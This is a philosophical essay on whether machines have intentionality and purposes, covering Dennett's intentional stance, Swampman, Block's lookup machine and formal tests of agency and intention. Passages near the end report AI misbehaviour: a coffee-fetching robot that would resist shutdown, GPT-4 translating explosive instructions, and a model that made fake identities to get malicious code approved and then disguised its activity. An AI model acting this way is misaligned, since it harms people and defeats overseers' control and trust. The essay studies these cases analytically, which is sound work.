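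Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also makes having a body less important. SayCan, a 2022 system, combined a language model with a robot, but nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot's actions succeeded. The body therefore gave the model's states no new functions. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose model that controls a humanoid robot for an afternoon gains no new meanings from its camera, unless the notes it saves between attempts count as learning. In a blog post on the paper's final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are more interesting, because their training ties visual input to whether their actions work.

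### Facts or the raters' beliefs

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. One reason for doubt is that the people who judge a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the states of a model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world.

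This is the best objection to their main argument, because the two explanations diverge whenever the raters are wrong. If most raters believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour the model that agrees with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that raters look things up, so the facts influence the scores. Schoolchildren are in a similar position, since teachers mark answers according to their own beliefs, and we don't conclude that the children's thoughts are about their teachers' opinions. But children can also discover their mistakes directly, through their experience of the world outside school.

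Some training doesn't depend on raters' opinions. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and a robot that goes over an edge falls whatever anyone believes. Sensors and motors therefore matter more than Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest with their slogan that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient. They may well be right, but embodiment provides a kind of selection in which the result of the machine's behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

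### Whether the function is borrowed

Even on the landing, someone decided that 10 points should be deducted for a fall. If the engineer had rewarded falls, the robot would have learned to head for the dark patch. D's function may therefore seem to come from a person, like the doorbell's. Wojciech Kryszak makes a similar complaint in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post. Engineers also tune simple controllers until they work, and in both cases a person judges the result.

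The usual reply is that we didn't choose our own rewards either. Evolution made burns painful and sugar pleasant, yet a child who learns to avoid a glowing stove has a state about hot stoves that is entirely her own. If rewards set from outside made the resulting states derivative, ours would be derivative too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the engineer has intentions and evolution doesn't, and derived intentionality is intentionality that comes from someone else's. But intentions can be part of a state's history without giving the state its meaning. A trainer may use biscuits to teach a dog to bark at the smell of gas, but the dog's detection of gas is still its own. A critic can fairly respond that the trainer didn't give the dog its liking for biscuits, whereas the engineer did set the machine's rewards.

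*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) makes the objection more precise by arguing that a part of an AI system gets its function by contributing to whatever people design, deploy or use the system for, even if they know nothing about the part. Ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known this, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function, because that is how the concrete did what the Romans wanted. So the engineer's ignorance of D doesn't show that D's function is independent of the engineer.

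The paper prefers these "deployment functions" because researchers who look inside models usually want to know how a state contributes to the job people now use the model for, not what training selected it for. That is a good reason for an engineer looking for a fault. But suppose a new owner uses the landing robot to find dark socks on a pale floor. D now indicates socks for the owner's purposes, although nothing in the robot has changed, and we still have to mention falls to explain why the robot turns away from a sock. A state can have both a use and a learned function, so showing that D has a use doesn't rule out its learned function.

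The learned function doesn't provide meaning *for the robot* in Keshet's sense, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it does. Neurons in the visual cortex, they say, represent edges without understanding or knowing anything about them, and the same may be true of a model's internal states. D is therefore a good candidate for original intentionality as Speaks defines it, but not as Keshet defines it.

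### A duplicate with no past

In the 1980s, Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Teleological theories imply that Swampman's states are about nothing, because he has no history of evolution or learning. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* conveys how implausible many people find this by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to ask whether Swampman does not laugh if you tickle him.

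Butlin accepts that a swampman would not immediately be an agent. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would initially have no content, and imagine a machine version, "Swamp LLM", whose randomly chosen parameters happen to match those of a fully trained language model exactly. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but they say its states would be about nothing, because without a history of selection there is no basis for counting some of its outputs as correct and others as mistakes. Even a little further training would start to give its states functions.

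Ordinary copies of a model differ from this case. When a developer installs one set of parameters on thousands of computers, every copy has those parameters because training produced them. Butlin considers a harder case, in which a system is trained on correct answers to imitate an agent that learned from rewards. An imitator of the landing robot would also turn at the patch, but its training would have selected its dark-floor state for matching the first robot's movements, not for avoiding falls. Butlin says such an imitator isn't an agent. A strict teleological theorist might add that its state isn't about the drop.

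This will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks that what a state is about should be evident from what the system can do. The theorists' best defence is that content explains how a system came to work as it does, and the two robots came to work as they do in different ways. A machine's history is at least easier to trace, since developers can keep records of its training, whereas nobody has records of the frog's evolution.

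### Flies or small dark things

A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a small dark pellet. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* gives the standard account of why snapping at the pellet is a mistake. On this account, a state in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them to proliferate by carrying information about flies, so the same state in a frog today represents flies. But nearly every small dark moving thing where those ancestral frogs lived was a fly, so the state helped just as much by carrying information about small dark moving things. If the state represents those instead, the frog that snaps at a pellet has not made a mistake.

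Selection doesn't distinguish between two properties that always occurred together. Millikan says the frog's state is about food, because that is what the system using the state needs. Karen Neander says it is about the small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system can respond to. Both answers fit the history of selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that such worries are misguided once one treats these theories as scientific explanations, and for many purposes a biologist can ignore the question. It is harder to ignore for language models, because the dispute over whether their states track facts or raters' beliefs has the same structure, and the answer affects how far anyone should trust the model when the raters are wrong.

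Engineers can narrow the possible readings of a machine's state by changing the surroundings in which it learns. They could put black mats in safe places on the landing and leave some of the edges pale. To avoid falls there, a robot would have to learn a better sign of a drop than darkness, and its state would be harder to read as "dark floor". Each such change excludes some readings but never all of them, because something else, such as an echo from the stairwell, will always have accompanied the drops.

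The remaining content may not match any human concept. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its standards of success are so unlike ours. The robot's state might be about something like floor from which going forward soon loses the robot points, a category that includes stairs and perhaps certain rugs, and that no language has a word for. This would be a fairly literal case of intentionality in a non-human sense.

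Dennett argues, more radically, that there is no deeper fact about what a state like the frog's means, beyond the interpretation that makes best sense of the creature in its surroundings. He uses the example of a vending machine that accepts the coins of two countries to argue that the same is true of people.

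## Treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires

Dennett's view of what a belief is leads him to deny that there is a deeper fact about what a state means. In *True Believers* (1981), he starts from an observer who wants to predict what a system will do next, whereas Dretske and Millikan start from the history of a state inside the believer.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

A person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move in three ways:

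- **The physical stance:** work out what the circuits will do from their physical state and the laws of physics. This should always work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation.
- **The design stance:** assume that the program works as its designers meant it to, and follow its instructions to the move they produce. People use this stance to tell when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. It fails if the clock is broken.
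- **The intentional stance:** treat the program as a rational agent. Work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then expect it to do what serves those wants in the light of those beliefs.

Only the intentional stance is much use during a chess game. A player can predict that the computer won't take a knight by assuming that it knows this would lead to the loss of a rook and that it doesn't want to lose one. The stance seldom picks out a single move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance* (Papagni and Koeszegi, 2021) quotes Dennett's remark that such programs are "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance".

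Dennett recommends the intentional stance as a way to predict behaviour, but he also claims that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. For him, to believe that it is raining is just to be a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief. On this view, a good chess program would already have the beliefs and desires in Johnson's first condition on moral action, though perhaps not the freedom that Johnson also requires.

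Papagni and Koeszegi report two objections to Dennett's intentional stance. Stephen Stich points out that people are often irrational, yet we still credit them with beliefs. Dennett can accommodate this, since he starts by assuming perfect rationality and then assumes less where the case requires it. Marc Slors objects that Dennett never explains what taking the stance is without mentioning intentions, so the account is circular. This is a serious problem for explaining how believers came to exist, but less serious for deciding which systems are believers, because we can use the stance for that without first having a theory of ourselves.

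### Lecterns and thermostats

Dennett counts a thing as having beliefs only if treating it as a rational agent helps predict what it will do. Without this requirement, even the lectern he is speaking from might qualify. Someone could say it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. But the stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit.

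A thermostat is harder to exclude from the things that have beliefs and desires, since someone who knows nothing about its workings can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but with very little content. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same control mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. At most, it "believes" that something is too far one way and that it should do whatever its switch does.

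Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes. Eventually we can't imagine any other setting in which it would work, and at that point we say that it has beliefs about heat and about the room it controls. Dennett sees "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and the improved one, or between the improved one and a person.

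If he is right, artificial agents have the same intentionality that people have, but much less of it. The star in Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's "intentionality*" would then mark only a difference in richness. Sensors would also matter in a way that Searle overlooked. The extra symbols a camera delivers don't give a symbol its meaning, but each new sensor or motor ties the system more closely to one environment, which narrows what its states could be about.

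Some of Dennett's sympathisers still want to deny that a simple thermostat has beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a unity condition, under which explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is justified only if it brings together cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. One bending strip of metal explains everything the simple thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. An improved thermostat might turn up the heating when it sees people shivering, when someone complains or when it works out that it is in Winnipeg. The mechanism differs in each case, but in all of them the device has learned that the room is cold. This gives a principled reason to distinguish the two devices, though the distinction depends on how finely we count mechanisms.

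### Martians who see only particles

Floridi and Sanders accept that Menace, the matchbox machine, is an agent for an observer of the tournament but not for someone who can see the beads. But Dennett calls it intolerable that something could be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's. Robert Nozick pointed out that Dennett's theory seems to imply this. Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would no more need the intentional stance for us than a good engineer needs it for a thermostat, so for them we would apparently not be believers.

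Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone, but they don't see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. In another version, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner's husband telephones to say he is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the car's path through every junction, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

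These stories show that the patterns are more than a convenience for slow thinkers. People are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it would work is an objective matter. The stories don't settle whether a belief is the pattern itself or something in the head that produces it. Dennett thinks there is no serious doubt that behaviour contains the pattern, but he treats the claim that the brain contains a matching arrangement of sentence-like parts as a hypothesis that could turn out false.

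A stricter realist holds that a belief must be an inner state. The two views disagree about cases where someone is deceiving himself and every interpretation fits his behaviour badly. The realist thinks the person must still have some definite belief, which we fail to detect by taking the stance. Dennett thinks no fact settles what the person believes.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett defended this view in a later essay against philosophers, including Searle and Dretske, who hold that human thoughts have a definite meaning of a kind that makers could not simply give to an artefact's states. His example is a drinks machine built in the United States, containing a device that enters a certain state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts the device into Q, and then we say it has made a mistake.

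Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines can't distinguish the quarter-balboas minted there between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. If the owner of the Panamanian drinks franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, even though nothing inside the machine has changed, and the machine makes an error when it accepts an American quarter. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a coin there means nothing until someone puts the machine to use.

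Dennett's opponents can accept all this, since they regard the machine's intentionality as derived. His second example is meant to show that their position commits them to more. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century arranges to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four centuries, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find fuel, avoid danger, and compete or form alliances with other robots that have similar missions. Because its owner is asleep, it must make its own plans. Some of its projects may take a century, and another robot may persuade it to give up its original mission. It can also report on its own internal states and has opinions about what they mean.

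The argument then runs as follows:

1. If all artefacts have only derived intentionality, so does the survival robot, however sophisticated it is, because someone designed it to serve the sleeper's interests.
2. Natural selection designed human beings, in effect, as machines that preserve their genes. (Dennett takes this picture from Richard Dawkins.)
3. So human intentionality is derived in the same way as the robot's.
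4. Human intentionality is nevertheless real, so being derived is no reason to deny that a machine's intentionality is real.

Dennett concludes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. The items get their meaning from their role in a larger scheme of purposes. Natural selection produced that scheme without any written specification of what each state is for, so no deeper fact could settle what a state means.

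The third step is the weak point because natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no intentions. The same difference arises in the dispute over the landing robot's rewards. Dennett agrees that selection represents nothing, but says that it still responds to reasons, since it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they beat rhythmically. He says that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. A critic can answer that favouring hearts for a reason isn't the same as being *about* hearts. If so, human thoughts come from a process without intentionality, and their own intentionality is original by Speaks's definition.

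This answer preserves original intentionality for people but doesn't show that machines can't have it, because a machine's states might also get their meaning from a process that its makers only started.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine designed to show that two systems could behave alike in every situation and still differ in whether they think. If they can, there is more to belief than predictable behaviour.

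Block imagines programmers who list every possible conversation that people could type in an hour or less, and keep those in which one party's contributions are all sensible. They might decide what is sensible by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and prints the fourth. The machine will respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

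According to Block, a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, rather than merely displaying its programmers'. But adding sensors to a machine that only looks up its responses would not make it intelligent. Sense organs with finite resolution can receive only finitely many sequences of input in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and build a robot that acted intelligently in every situation by looking up what to do. The robot would work the same way as the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's world, but with a table far larger than 84 rows.

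Block answers the objection that nobody could build his machine by saying that it needs only to be conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim. The objection rests on the number of possible conversations. Block cites an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Even if only 10^15 of them made sense, an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go 10^1500 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe.

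Dennett doesn't think such exceptions matter. If physicists found something that attracted iron but lacked the internal structure of a magnet, he says, they would have more important things to worry about than whether to call it a magnet. He also denies that looking up an answer shows mindlessness. A ship's navigator uses tables of results from difficult trigonometry, which is sensible planning. But the navigator knows what the tables are for and could notice if they gave a position on land, whereas Block's machine has only the table.

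Dennett's reply about magnets also makes his claim more modest than it sounded. He accepts that a brain full of sawdust couldn't sustain beliefs, and he thinks that versatile behaviour severely limits what a system can be like inside, because simple methods such as listing every case soon become unmanageable. Read this way, his theory concerns the world as it is, where behaviour is good evidence of a rich internal organisation. Block's machine doesn't weaken that evidence, because no actual program could store 10^1500 conversations. A program that talks sensibly about whatever comes up must be doing something other than looking up whole replies. It remains open whether that is thinking, and Block admits that he can't say exactly how rich the processing must be for intelligence.

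*Behaviorism and psychologism* also rejects Block's conclusion, but on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

### Scoring goals against reflexes

Dennett's test asks whether a description in terms of goals predicts better than a mechanical one, and it is possible to calculate that. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, define a device as something described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent as something described by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. They then ask how probable each kind of description makes the behaviour that an observer has seen. If *A* is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed moves, *D* is the probability that the device descriptions give to them, and the observer starts out neutral, then

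P(agent | moves) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose a warehouse robot makes ten moves. Each move has a probability of 0.9 if the robot is heading for its charger and 0.5 if it only reacts to whatever is in front of it. The ratio is (0.9/0.5)^10 = 1.8^10, or about 357 to 1 in favour of the goal. An observer who initially thought both explanations equally likely should now be 99.7% confident that the robot has the goal, while one who initially gave the goal only one chance in a thousand should be about 26% confident. Considering more possible goals lowers the ratio. If the charger was one of four equally likely destinations and the moves practically rule out the other three, the ratio drops to about 89 to 1.

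Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which still allowed about 10^14 different rules. Converting their scores to odds gives these results:

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
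|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Along the walls | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

An inefficient route can therefore be good evidence of a goal, if simple reactions would have been unlikely to lead to the same place. The method also gives a sensible result for thermostats, which Orseau and colleagues place on the borderline because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. By contrast, a mechanical description of the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

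The scores depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The agent hypotheses explained its path far better than the device hypotheses if they allowed for a change of goal, and far worse if they didn't. They might also have explained the wall-following triangle better if the list of goals had included "stay close to the walls". The random triangle counted as a device only because the method offers no third option.

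A high score also reveals little about a system's internal workings. There can be a strong case for describing AlphaGo's network in terms of goals even when it is purely reactive and does not search ahead. Block's machine would get a very high score as an agent because any rule that reproduced its conversations would be extremely long, yet it runs on such a rule. The robot's score of 357 to 1 cannot show that it represents the charger, that reaching the charger matters to it, or that the goal is its own rather than its engineer's. Observing what the robot did also does not establish what it would have done in other circumstances, so some researchers prefer a causal definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes this definition as covering systems that "would adapt their policy" if they knew that their decisions influenced the world differently.

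### What people attribute to robots

Psychologists have separately asked when people actually take the intentional stance towards a machine. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do we adopt the intentional stance toward humanoid robots?*, developed a questionnaire about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each item showed a sequence of photographs of the robot in an everyday scene, and participants rated a mentalistic explanation of its behaviour against a mechanistic one. If the robot reached towards a tool, for example, the two explanations might be that it wanted the tool and that its sensors had detected an object. The answers leaned somewhat towards the mechanistic explanations, but a substantial number were mentalistic.

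In a later experiment with two groups of high-school students, the students were more inclined to attribute intentionality to robots after a lecture on how robots function, and those on scientific and technical courses were more inclined to do so than those studying the arts. This suggests that ignorance of how robots work doesn't explain why people choose the mentalistic explanations. Knowledge may make mental language seem like a useful shorthand, or the lecture may have made the robots seem more impressive. A questionnaire can't easily distinguish the two.

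*The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a revised version of the questionnaire, draws on earlier findings that people who attribute mental states to robots tend to accept and trust them more. It is doubtful that either questionnaire measures Dennett's stance. Datteri (2026) argues that such tests look only at whether people attribute mental states, whereas the intentional stance also requires attributing rationality, and people can do one without the other. Someone might say that a robot is confused and frightened without expecting it to do anything sensible. The photographs also ask participants to explain behaviour they have already seen, whereas for Dennett the value of the stance lies in prediction. A better test would stop the sequence early and compare how well people predict the robot's next action when they think about what it wants and when they think about its sensors.

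Even perfect agreement among participants wouldn't show that iCub wants anything. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) separates the status people attribute to a system from the status it has, and recalls Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment, in which people readily saw intentions in moving geometric shapes. Papagni and Koeszegi recommend speaking only of "seemingly intentional behaviour" and treating the attribution as a fact about the person who makes it. They think it is acceptable for designers to encourage the attribution, provided users know beforehand what they are dealing with. Dennett also distinguishes attributing a belief to something from its having that belief, since an attribution that predicts nothing is wrong, as with the lectern. But he would not accept that the attribution is always a fact about the observer. In his view, if treating iCub as wanting the tool predicted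 its behaviour well enough across enough situations, it would want the tool.

Attributions have effects whether or not they are correct. *Rethinking personhood and agency* reports that when people perceive more agency in an AI system, they tend to feel less in control, even if their actual control is unchanged, and to shift blame for bad outcomes from themselves to the system.

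## Whether a machine can have purposes of its own

Someone who sees the robot iCub reach towards a tool can explain the movement by a desire for the tool or by a sensor that has detected an object. Watching the same movement again won't settle which explanation is right, but interfering can help, for instance by making the reach useless and seeing whether the robot then does something else. Two definitions turn this kind of interference into a test of what a system intends, not of what its states are about.

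### If the same action had different effects

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* quotes a causal definition of agency from *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues. Under this definition, an agent would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if those actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues also use the rock to criticise Orseau, McGill and Legg's scoring method, which is based only on what a system actually does and so might classify such an object as an agent.

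Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it chooses left. Suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing right now gets the cheese only 30% of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the ice should set off to the left in order to slide right. A mouse that merely tended to turn right would go on turning right.

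To meet the definition, a system must be able to find out that something has changed. Kenton and colleagues imagine rewiring a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by reinforcement and then stop learning, because the training process adapts to changes in what actions do and the finished policy generally doesn't.

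This puts much of a simple machine's purpose outside the machine, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an insight. By their definition, the robot that learned to turn before the stairs is an agent while it is learning, but a copy that can no longer learn is probably not. Language models are a less clear case. Their parameters may stay fixed during use, but a model told that the "up" and "down" buttons in a lift have swapped functions may press "down" to go up. It would then have adapted to a change in what its actions do without retraining.

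### The parcel and the lawn

An agent need not intend every effect of its actions. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

Suppose a delivery robot scores 20 points for delivering a parcel and loses one point for each minute it takes. The pavement takes ten minutes. Cutting across a lawn takes six, but the robot's wheels ruin the grass. Ruining the grass doesn't affect the score, so the robot crosses the lawn and scores 14 points instead of 10.

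- **Arriving in six minutes.** If the pavement also got the parcel there in six minutes, it would be worth 14 points, just as good as the lawn. The robot intends the early arrival.
- **Ruining the grass.** If the grass were going to be ruined even when the robot kept to the pavement, the pavement would still be worth only 10 points. The robot would have the same reason as before to cross the lawn, so it doesn't intend the damage.

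In symbols, the robot intends an outcome only if U(lawn) ≤ U(pavement, outcome fixed), where U is the score and "fixed" means set to whatever crossing the lawn would have produced. Fixing the early arrival gives 14 ≤ 14, which is true, and fixing the damage gives 14 ≤ 10, which is false. Fixing both would also make the two sides equal, so Ward and colleagues add that the set of fixed outcomes must contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes the damage because fixing the arrival is enough by itself.

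If the grass is so tall that the robot has to cut a path first, the robot intends to cut it as a means of arriving, because it could skip the cutting if the path were already there. The lawn might end up in the same state in both cases, but the damage helps the robot arrive only when the grass is in its way. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It intends to get the beans and run the espresso machine, and also to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready.

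This definition covers only direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues contrast it with indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. So the robot did not directly intend the damage, but that does not settle whether the damage should count against it.

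What an agent intends also depends on what it believes. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. They say that Louis did not intend the death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. This explanation would not cover Davidson's climber, who knows whom he is dropping. The climber's grip loosens without his deciding anything, and the definition applies only to the effects of decisions. Applying the definition to a robot therefore requires some reason to think that the robot chose to cross the lawn and didn't skid onto it.

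### Guaranteeing the outcome

An observer often can't inspect a machine's score or its picture of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the test, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for its goals, whatever the observer changes, and switches to an alternative that has become equally good. The lawn example shows why the second assumption is needed. If a robot that intended to arrive early kept crossing the lawn once both routes were worth 14 points, an observer would wrongly conclude that it had not intended to arrive early.

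They apply the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin is usually at the far right of the level. A program trained on that version seemed to be after the coin, but when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. A second program, trained with coins in many places, gave up the journey when the coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. The first program raises the same question as the frog and the flies, but here the experimenters could answer it by moving the coin.

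Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4 by adding sentences to its prompts. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that it had intended the user to get medical help. In another conversation, they told it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana but not if the user had mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user toward saying "monkey".

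In a third example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Read literally, the definition gives the implausible result that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have shifted the model's priority from being helpful to being harmless. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

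The ambulance example has a related weakness, since a machine like Block's, which looks up every reply, would also pass. The demonstrations are suggestive, but they don't show that GPT-4 gave its first answer *in order to* get help to the user.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a more serious case involving a newer system. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute disclosed that during a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model, researched the people who maintained some software, created several fake identities and tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they serve the goal it was given. Evaluators could get better evidence by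 following Ward and colleagues' test and repeating the task with the code already approved. If the model no longer created fake identities, that would be good evidence that it had created them to get approval.

### Behaviour and what produces it

All these tests rely on what a system does, even if the observer sets up the circumstances. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares this behavioural approach to a field biologist studying a new species. An architectural approach, like a physiologist's, instead looks for the internal organisation that agency requires. According to Wong, people who rely on architecture tend to dismiss anything built differently from the agents they already know, while people who rely on behaviour see agents everywhere. Wong concludes that we need both kinds of evidence, and that we would stop calling a system an agent if we discovered that its impressive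 behaviour had no plausible mechanism behind it. Many people would stop calling Block's machine an agent for this reason.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) recommends giving more weight to architecture for now when assessing AI systems, because developers often design them to mimic people and they can "game" behavioural tests. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further, arguing that even perfectly matching behaviour would not make a system an agent, since a courtroom recording can produce the same words as a witness. But cross-examination would expose the recording, because it would play the same words whatever the lawyer asked. The paper also argues that the likeness between AI systems and agents breaks down in unfamiliar situations and under adversarial pressure, which is itself behavioural evidence. The recording example is a good reason to distrust brief or passive observation,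 but it doesn't show that behaviour would still mislead someone who could intervene freely.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control, an architectural difference that bears directly on purpose. Under habitual control, the delivery robot might cross the lawn because it has learned that turning left at the gate usually scores well, whereas under goal-directed control it would represent where each route leads and how valuable it is to be there, and work out which is better. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by making a reward worthless and seeing whether the animal keeps working for it. Similarly, a robot with only the habit would still turn left at the gate on its next trip after learning that the customer had moved.

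For Dung, goal-directedness is one of five dimensions that make up a system's agency profile, a shorter list than Chai and Railton's. Dung calls the fifth "intentionality", but it concerns acting for reasons, not aboutness. The delivery robot and a bacterium might compare as follows:

| Dimension | Delivery robot | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking certain states in varied situations | Yes | Yes |
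| Autonomy: starting its own behaviour and, at higher levels, learning | Yes, if it starts its own rounds | Minimal |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without someone else's help | Yes | Yes |
| Planning: learning what will be useful later | Yes, if it learned its routes from rewards | No |
| Acting for reasons: having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | Doubtful | No |

The robot does at least as well as the bacterium in every row. Yet several philosophers and biologists think that only the bacterium has purposes of its own.

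### What a bacterium has at stake

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions on being an agent:

- **Individuality:** the system separates itself from its surroundings by its own activity, so its boundary doesn't depend on where an observer draws it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the active source of its dealings with the environment and regulates them, instead of merely undergoing them.
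- **Normativity:** it regulates them by norms that arise from its own conditions of existence.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that encloses it, and the membrane keeps the metabolism from dispersing into the water. It can propel itself towards sugar. Sugar is good for it because this building would stop without food, and nobody had to decide that. By contrast, the boundary of a warehouse robot that shares its computer with a fleet depends on how someone describes it. But the conditions don't exclude machines by definition. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that even very simple protocells meet them and that agency is not restricted to living organisms.

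Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They find that the models fail the conditions for individuality and normativity, and partly fail the one for asymmetry. One reason they give is that a model is not the product of its own activity and is "not even directly affected by it". That is fair for a model in ordinary use, but less so during reinforcement learning, when grades on the model's outputs are used to change it. Those grades still come from outside the model, so normativity remains the larger obstacle.

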